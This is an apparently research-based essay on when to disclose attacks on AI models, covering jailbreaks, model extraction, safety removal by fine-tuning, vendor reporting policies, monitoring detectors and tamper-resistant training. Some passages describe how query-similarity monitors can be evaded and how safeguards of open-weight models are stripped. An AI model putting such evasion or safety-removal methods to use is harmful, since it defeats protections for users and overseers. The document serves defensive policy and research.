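The security industry publishes figures for ordinary software that resemble tool lags. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report from Google's security company Mandiant, gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers started using a flaw, on average, a week before its vendor released a patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives means of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024.

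The mean includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 30 days before the patch and a third 39 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, although attackers took more than a month to exploit the only flaw that already had a patch. Zero-days had a large effect on Mandiant's 2023 mean of five days. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in that analysis were zero-days. Attackers were most likely to exploit the other 41 within a month of the patch. Delaying publication can't prevent zero-day attacks, because the attackers didn't learn about the flaws from a publication.

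Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measures a different lag, the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. It covers only flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 for severity. The median lag fell from 8.5 days for flaws published in 2024 to 5.0 days for those published in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The listing can come some time after the first attack. Flaws from 2025 may also have had less time to reach the list, which would make the mean look shorter. Rapid7 counted only 146 exploited flaws among just over 18,100 serious ones published in 2025, so the five-day median describes fewer than 1% of them.

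Mandiant measures from the patch and Rapid7 from publication, but both stop at evidence of real attacks, which may use private code. Tool lag ends when outsiders can get a packaged tool, whether or not anyone attacks with it, so neither figure measures it. Attacks do not reliably follow the release of exploit code. Of the 2023 flaws with public exploit code, 72 per cent were not known to have been exploited, and Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks.

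An older analysis by Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, comes closer. Of the 11,079 public exploits it matched to catalogued flaws, 14 per cent appeared before the patch and half within a month after it. But many public exploits are single scripts, more like the code released with a paper than a maintained tool, and the analysis leaves out flaws that never had a public exploit.

### When a delay buys safety

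A small calculation shows what a delay can achieve. Count in months from the day the vendor learns of an attack. The fix is in place after $F$ months, and the researchers publish after $D$ months. Attackers need $L$ months to get from the publication to a working attack, or they find the attack by themselves after $I$ months. The time during which attackers can use it against an unfixed model is:

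$$\text{exposure} = \max\left(0,\; F - \min(I,\; D + L)\right)$$

The table compares immediate publication with a three-month delay in four invented cases.

| Case | $F$ | $L$ | $I$ | Exposure with no delay | Exposure with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix takes longer than the attack | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 months | None |
| Attackers find it quickly by themselves | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
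| Attack is slow to build | 4 | 6 | 12 | None | None |
| Nobody can fix the model | Never | 1 | 12 | From month 1 onwards | From month 4 onwards |

The three-month delay prevents harm only in the first case. In the last case it postpones the harm, which might still be worthwhile if people used the time to prepare in some other way. Waiting longer in the first case would add no protection and would leave users and other researchers uninformed.

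$L$ is hard to choose because it depends on the attacker. It used to be roughly the tool lag for someone without expertise, but it could be days for a specialist. Carlini and his colleagues had reason to wait 90 days before publishing their attack, which copies a language model's final layer. The attack still has no known package, but a skilled competitor could have started work from the paper immediately.

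Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who gain most from a publication, those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. AI agents widen this zone to include people who couldn't have written the code. Agents can now build a simple jailbreak from a paper in about half an hour, so a researcher who has found one should assume that the lag $L$ is zero and delay publication for as long as the fix takes.

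### Which attacks have a fix

| Attack | Fix | Who can apply it | Can anyone recall released copies? | What a delay mostly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Partial, usually by retraining | Each model's developer | Only where devices accept updates | Postpones knowledge |
| Model extraction | Often a change to the service | The service provider | No, a copied model stays copied | Buys safety if the attack needs a particular feature |
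| Membership inference | Partial, by changing the training or limiting outputs | Each model's owner | No, if others have downloaded the model | Postpones knowledge |
| Jailbreaks of hosted models | New filters or further training | The vendor | Not needed for the model, impossible for the prompts | Buys safety against specific prompts |
| Jailbreaks of open-weight models | Filters around each copy | Whoever runs the copy | No | Postpones knowledge |
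| Weight-level safety removal | None for models already released | Nobody | No | Postpones knowledge |

Model extraction is the clearest success, because Google and OpenAI could each protect all their customers by changing one service. The same approach doesn't work for distillation, since a provider can't stop returning answers without closing the service. The provider can only try to detect suspicious customers, which it can do without waiting for a new paper.

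People disagree about whether jailbreaks of hosted models can be fixed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The paper is responding to Google, which has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. The history of the forum prompts supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most of the old prompts, but role-play attacks still work on many models. Delaying disclosure can therefore protect people from a particular prompt or a narrow technique, but it has little benefit for role-play attacks.

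Adversarial examples and membership inference pose a different problem because there is often no single vendor to tell. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent language models, notes that membership inference works better against fine-tuned models than against large general-purpose ones. The organisations that most need a warning are therefore those that have fine-tuned a model on private records, and nobody has a list of them. Publishing the attack, preferably with an audit tool, is the only practical way to reach them. An adversarial example that fools one product is an exception, because researchers can report it privately to the manufacturer, which can then update the product.

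Disclosure is hardest to time for open-weight models, because developers can't change the copies people already have. If a researcher finds a new way to remove safety training, telling a developer is useful before it releases a model, while it can still withhold the parameters, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Even then, waiting helps only if the developer knows of a safeguard that would survive the attack.

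There is still one good reason to delay a paper on open-weight models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that attacks developed with access to a model's parameters can also work on other models, sometimes unrelated ones, as the suffix attack did in 2023. A delay gives researchers time to warn the vendors of hosted models, who can fix theirs.

### How much to publish

Researchers can publish everything immediately or after a delay, publish the paper without the code, or share the most sensitive material only with approved people. Much of the argument over these options dates from 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text.

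Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 and released their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Grover's developers, who designed the model to write fake news, argued that attackers would build their own models regardless and that defenders needed to study the threat. Both arguments came from computer security, where people have long distrusted secrecy as a defence.

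Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the security argument depends on conditions that AI often fails to meet. Publication favours defenders when they learn something new from it, when a good fix exists and spreads easily, and when attackers would soon have had the knowledge anyway. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes security worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

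They also answered the 2019 arguments. A government may be able to rebuild a model from scratch, but many other wrongdoers can't, so we shouldn't assume that all attackers are as capable as the best ones. And researchers shouldn't excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

This is a strong reply to the claim that withholding never works, but it is a limited guide to attacks on models. The examples mostly concern harmful uses of AI, where the weakness is in society. When the weakness is in a hosted model, the vendor can often change the model, so the case is closer to ordinary software. The pessimistic conclusion fits open-weight models better. Shevlane and Dafoe also call their analysis preliminary and set aside the general benefits of open science, so they don't claim to show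 which papers should stay unpublished.

Recent papers on jailbreaks have handled the choice in very different ways.

| Paper | Did the researchers tell vendors first? | What they published or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) | Contacted affected providers | Published cleaned-up prompts, restricted the full transcripts |
| *ADVERSA* (2026) | No | Withheld the successful prompts |
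| *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) | Told OpenAI | Published prompt templates without the harmful content |
| *PAST2HARM* (2026) | Favoured prompt disclosure over a longer study | Described a reproducible attack and test set |

*PAST2HARM* argues that safety researchers gain more from a prompt, well-documented disclosure with reproducible code than from a comprehensive evaluation six months later. This is a reasonable argument against delaying a paper to test more models. It doesn't show that vendors should get no time to respond, because they can work on a fix without a comprehensive evaluation.

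The case for publishing has also changed as open-weight models have improved. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested a known way around those models' safeguards and argued in February 2026 that the benefits of its findings far outweighed the potential for misuse. It noted that open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones but that the gap might narrow. About six months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. The benefits may still be greater, but a similar paper would now need to give more weight to misuse.

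*Involuntary In-Context Learning* comes closest to the usual practice in software, because its researchers gave OpenAI the technical details, results and prompt templates before publication. Early notice was particularly important because the attack needed only ordinary access to the service, so attackers could have tried it as soon as they understood the paper. The researchers offered the full outputs to others on request for legitimate research.

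The reasoning in *ADVERSA* is less convincing. It says that vendors received no warning because the successful prompts used framings that were already widely known. But the exact prompts were sensitive enough to withhold from the public, and OpenAI's 2023 update suggests that a vendor can block particular prompts even when the general approach is old. Sending the prompts to the vendors would have taken little effort. Other researchers could ask for the material, so the vendors were among the few interested parties left out of the plan.

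Outsiders can't check evidence when access to it is restricted. *Unvalidated Trust* tries to address this by letting the researchers give reviewers and affected providers a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the restricted files. An auditor who later receives the files can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them. The fingerprint can't show that the attack works, though, so someone trustworthy still has to see the full transcripts.

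Withholding code used to be a compromise between openness and secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that code mainly helps less capable attackers, because capable ones can rebuild it from the paper. AI agents have weakened that compromise for simple jailbreaks, which usually worked when Fang and colleagues' agents built them from text alone. For complicated attacks, withholding code probably still delays attackers somewhat. It also slows down defenders who want to test their own models, and giving the vendor a private copy helps only the vendor.

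### What vendors agree to receive

Delaying publication does no good if the vendor won't accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

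The study also counted how often policies explicitly accepted or rejected each type of attack.

| Attack | Mentions | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The study's percentages are easy to misread because they are based on so few policies. Extraction was in scope in 90 per cent of the policies that mentioned it, but that is only nine policies, or about 3 per cent of all the companies. The 27 per cent for jailbreaking is three policies, or about 1 per cent of the companies. The study does not list weight-level safety removal as a type.

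Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept extraction reports because their own intellectual property is at risk. Jailbreaks mostly harm people other than the vendor. Google's policy excluded them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true of the software, but the user can use the answer to defraud or attack others. Other vendors rejected some AI reports because the model was behaving as expected, because the result was hard to reproduce, or because they had no direct way to fix the problem.

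The policies came late even for extraction. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to name it as in scope, in 2023, seven years after Tramèr and his colleagues published their attack. By then, packaged extraction tools had been available for about three years or more.

Some vendors may have accepted extraction reports before 2023 under their general security rules or through private programmes, which the study couldn't cover, so the seven-year gap doesn't prove that vendors ignored extraction until then. The coding company Cursor, for instance, has fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy doesn't mention them. But a researcher deciding whether to wait before publishing can't count on a vendor to handle problems that its policy leaves out.

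A written channel doesn't guarantee an answer either. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attempts to report a jailbreak to Anthropic in April and again on 20 May. After getting no meaningful feedback, the researchers wrote to individual Anthropic staff whose addresses they found on papers, and one replied. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on. The paper came out in September. As outsiders, the researchers had no good way to tell whether waiting longer would have produced a fix. This is a practical reason to set a publication date at the start and extend it if the vendor shows progress.

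### Reports that reach only one vendor

By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave considered OpenAI and Anthropic the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could prevent them from discussing a jailbreak even after the company had fixed it.

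An indefinite ban on publication can protect the users of one model while leaving users of other models exposed. If the same jailbreak works on a second company's model, that company may never hear about it and so never start on a fix. The agreements don't clearly allow researchers to warn other vendors. Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to learn how long fixes take, which anyone would need to know to choose a sensible delay.

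Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, though it doesn't pay for them. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended. Both have a stake in the subject as AI safety researchers who have reported jailbreaks themselves, but the terms they describe are much closer to coordinated disclosure than those of the weapons programmes.

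In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company at once and let researchers publish after a limited embargo. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. It contacts vendors, helps them agree on a disclosure date and publishes advisories once fixes are out.

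In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a reporting system that could supply part of this. They compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed. One form asked for seven pieces of information and another for 53. Only eight of the 12 systems shared reports across organisations. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each.

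FLARE-AI lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The researcher answers early questions about the type of flaw and then sees only the relevant fields. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately. The FLARE-AI team worked with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face.

The system could help the last affected vendor start work on a fix sooner, which matters most for jailbreaks that transfer between models. It doesn't make any company respond, and it has no public disclosure process. A researcher who reports through it still has to agree on a publication date with the recipients, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to arrange one.

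## What the lags imply for defensive planning

Most defenders spend more time on published attacks than on unpublished ones, and need to estimate how soon a tool will follow publication. Disclosure timing concerns the unpublished attacks.

### Turning a lag into a forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that an attack without a tool has the same chance of getting one every day. If the median lag is $m$ days, the probability that a tool exists by day $d$ is:

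$$P(d) = 1 - 2^{-d/m}$$

Suppose a defence takes 90 days to build, and the share of attacks without a tool halves at intervals equal to the median lag. If the median lag is 360 days, the chance that a tool is released before the defence is ready is $1 - 2^{-0.25}$, or about 16 per cent. If the median is 30 days, the share halves three times, so the chance is 87.5 per cent. Both medians are illustrative.

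The formula can also be used to calculate how much time a defender has for a given level of risk. A defender who accepts a 10 per cent risk of being late has about 55 days if the median lag is 360 days, but less than five days if it is 30.

A constant daily chance is probably unrealistic, because interest in a paper tends to be greatest when it is new. Replacing $d/m$ with $(d/m)^k$, where $k$ is less than 1, makes the chance fall over time. Some attacks may never get a tool, in which case the probability has to be multiplied by the share that do. The table uses $k = 0.5$ and a share of 40 per cent, which are also illustrative.

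| Assumption | Chance of a tool within 90 days, median 360 days | Chance of a tool within 90 days, median 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance every day | 16% | 87.5% |
| Chance highest in the first weeks | 29% | 70% |
| Only 40% of attacks ever get a tool | 6% | 35% |

The median in the last row covers only the attacks that get a tool. Someone who leaves out right-censored attacks would calculate this median and get 87.5 per cent from the basic formula, when the true figure is 35 per cent.

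If no tool has appeared after 90 days, the risk a defender still faces also depends on the assumptions. If the chance of a tool appearing stays constant, the next 90 days are as risky as the first. If many attacks never get a tool, the risk is lower, and in the 35 per cent case the chance of a tool appearing in the next 90 days falls to about 7 per cent.

The tool lags for the five kinds of attack range from eight months or less to about three years. If these are treated as medians, a defence that takes 90 days would have a 6 to 23 per cent chance of arriving after the tool, or a higher chance for the fastest attacks. But each lag comes from a single case, and most of the cases predate AI agents that could do much of the programming. Forecasting is of little use for simple jailbreaks, which agents can build quickly, or for artefacts, whose lag is already close to zero.

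### Do attackers use the tools?

A tool can exist for years without any criminal using it, so a planner also needs to estimate the chance of use. If a tool has an 87.5 per cent chance of arriving in time and one in ten such tools leads to an attack on a company like the planner's, the combined risk is about 9 per cent. The one in ten is a guess, and there is little evidence for a better number.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could do with the companies' models and data, then compared the answers with what six well-studied attacks require. All six attacks, including adversarial examples, model extraction and membership inference, were possible against some of the systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers had more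 access than companies gave outsiders, or could send an impractical number of queries. The survey is better evidence of which attacks were feasible than of how often they happened.

Real attackers have often used cruder methods than published attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of a working detector for phishing pages. The study found a few pages altered to fool the detector, but none made with a published attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. In 2018, two fraudsters beat a Chinese facial recognition system with photographs, a deepfake app and a phone modified to bypass its camera.

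*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of research on adversarial examples has yet to show much practical impact. That claim may be too strong, because successful attackers rarely explain their methods and some victims never notice the attack. Still, if criminals regularly used libraries like CleverHans, investigators should have found one in some of the cases they examined.

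More recent evidence of misuse mostly involves finished models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. People who used these models did not need the software that their makers had used.

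Planners should therefore assume that attackers may use a new artefact almost immediately, and give less weight to a new library module. Neither lag applies to crude tricks, which attackers can use from the first day. A company whose detector fails on a blurred logo should probably fix that before preparing for the attack in the latest paper.

### When the developer controls access

A company that serves a model over the internet can keep changing its defences after release. It can retrain the model, filter requests and answers, limit queries, and run each new attack tool against its own system on the day the tool comes out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that such companies can also use classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity.

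A fast, partial defence can be more useful than a slow, thorough one. With the forecast median lag of 30 days, a company that needs 90 days to retrain its model has an 87.5 per cent chance of finishing after the attack has become a packaged tool. If it can update a filter in seven days, the chance of being late falls to 15 per cent. Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining kept a jailbreak detector accurate, so a seven-day update is plausible for at least some attacks. The company can retrain the model while the filter is in place.

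None of these layers is reliable alone. *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers who got ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try were equally likely to work, each would have about a 7 per cent chance, and stopping attackers after three tries would lower their overall chance to about 19 per cent. Real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts, so the benefit would be smaller.

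Monitoring may work particularly well against people who run a packaged attack without understanding it. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with the Square attack, a method in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that needs only query access. The attack sends many nearly identical images to build one adversarial example, something ordinary customers rarely do. The researchers added a detector that raised an alarm when recent queries were too similar.

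| Image classifier | Square attack succeeded, no detector | Square attack succeeded before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 100 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Training on adversarial examples didn't stop the attack by itself, but it forced the attacker to send more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch the attack. An attacker who guessed how the detector worked could evade it nearly every time by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this takes extra time and money, and a wrong guess triggers the detector. Attackers can also evade it by spreading queries over several accounts, unless the company compares queries across accounts. The detector is therefore most useful just after an attack is packaged, when many new users have little expertise. It would be less useful if an AI agent adapted the attack for them.

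### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model has no second chance to defend it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) write that the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls everything afterwards.

A company serving a model can forecast the arrival of attack tools over the time its next defence will take, while an open-weight developer has to forecast over the time people will run the model. A new attack with a median lag of 360 days has a 16 per cent chance of becoming a tool within 90 days and an 87.5 per cent chance within about three years. Fine-tuning and abliteration need no forecast because tools for them already exist. An open-weight model's safeguards have to be in its parameters at release and withstand attempts to remove them.

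Developers have tried two main approaches. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes, and data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Tamper-resistant training

Researchers usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small update to the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers test these defences, the best one survives only around several hundred steps.

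Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 recent defences and found that each was designed around a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the model or trains it briefly. They tested six of the defences on four models by running an ordinary fine-tuning attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model gave more harmful answers at the end than at release. With one version of Llama and the fastest training, all six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

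Not every defence failed completely. One kept harmful answers rare on one of the models throughout, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and they scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). On every model, the most effective attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. One defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original.

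Some defences worked against weak attacks. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker trained briefly on mostly harmless data. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with or without tuning. Booster might therefore help when customers weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but not when someone is trying to remove them.

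### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data has produced better results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

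The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after training. This is encouraging, but the resistance may still be low in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing.

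Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, which may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. How much protection this gives depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues also used filtering, removing viral proteins from the training data for models that predict how proteins behave. They could restore the lost abilities of their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, for about $80, using viral sequences from the same database as the rest of the training data.

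Filtering also leaves several routes open:

- The filtered language models could still answer dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. A further defence blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, not for general behaviour such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. It doesn't make refusals harder to remove, although a model without refusals is less dangerous if it lacks the relevant knowledge.
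- The main result comes from one size of model, one subject and multiple-choice tests of knowledge that is only a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defending against it. This gap is serious because hacking was the main worry about GLM-5.3.

Newer work tries to strengthen filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It filtered out medical text, then interrupted training at regular intervals to push the model away from predicting some of that text correctly. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The smallest needed only three times as much, so the method may work better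 at larger sizes. But the largest model still caught up after only 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01 per cent of its original training.

Measuring resistance in steps is also open to a theoretical objection. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), two models can give identical answers but learn at different speeds, because their parameters represent the same calculation differently. An attacker could convert a slow-learning model into a faster one before starting. A count such as 10,000 steps would then describe one way of attacking the model, not the minimum that every attack requires. None of these results gives a developer good reason to assume that a safeguard will last for the years that people keep using a model.

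### What developers say they do

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers report. They looked at organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads that October, and read the documentation for each one's most popular foundation model released that year.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
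| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace modified copies | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only model with tampering tests. Some of the six mentions of training data are only a sentence or two long, and some concern later safety training instead of the original data, where filtering matters most. A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the table measures only disclosure. The table is also more than a year old. Z.ai mentioned none of the five safeguards for GLM-4.5, but it later delayed the release of GLM-5.3 to work on that model's safety.

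### When packages help defenders more

TamperBench is itself a packaged tool. A developer can name a model and a list of attacks, and a single script runs the attacks, looks for their most effective settings and scores the results. Previously, a developer would have had to assemble much of this from separate papers. The same software could also help an attacker choose the best way to strip a model's safeguards.

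Whether such a package does more good than harm depends on how much time it saves the defender and who could already attack without it. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its own test for a new attack and fix its model. Specialists can attack from the first day, and people without expertise get a tool on day 200, after the model is fixed. If someone publishes a package on the first day, the company finishes on day 40. Specialists then have 80 fewer days to attack, but everyone else has 40 days when they would otherwise have had none. The package reduces total harm if specialists would do more than half as much damage per day as everyone else combined.

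For a served model, this condition is easiest to meet when the attack is already in use or when few unskilled people want it. Libraries of adversarial examples probably meet it, because there is little sign that criminals use them. Tools for membership inference probably do too, because they mainly help auditors. If there is a company to give the package to, giving it 40 days before anyone else gets it would be better still.

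The balance is worse for an open-weight model that is already public. Nobody can fix that model, so the package in the same example gives unskilled attackers a 200-day head start without protecting anyone exposed to the model. Heretic is close to this case, although developers could still use what they learned from it to test their next model.

Before release, a package can help an open-weight developer a great deal for little effort, particularly if modified versions of similar models are already easy to download. But the developer has to be willing to act on the result. Every model in TamperBench failed, so a developer would learn very little from another failed test of the refusals. It would be more useful to remove the safeguards, measure what the model can then do, and use that to decide whether to release the parameters.
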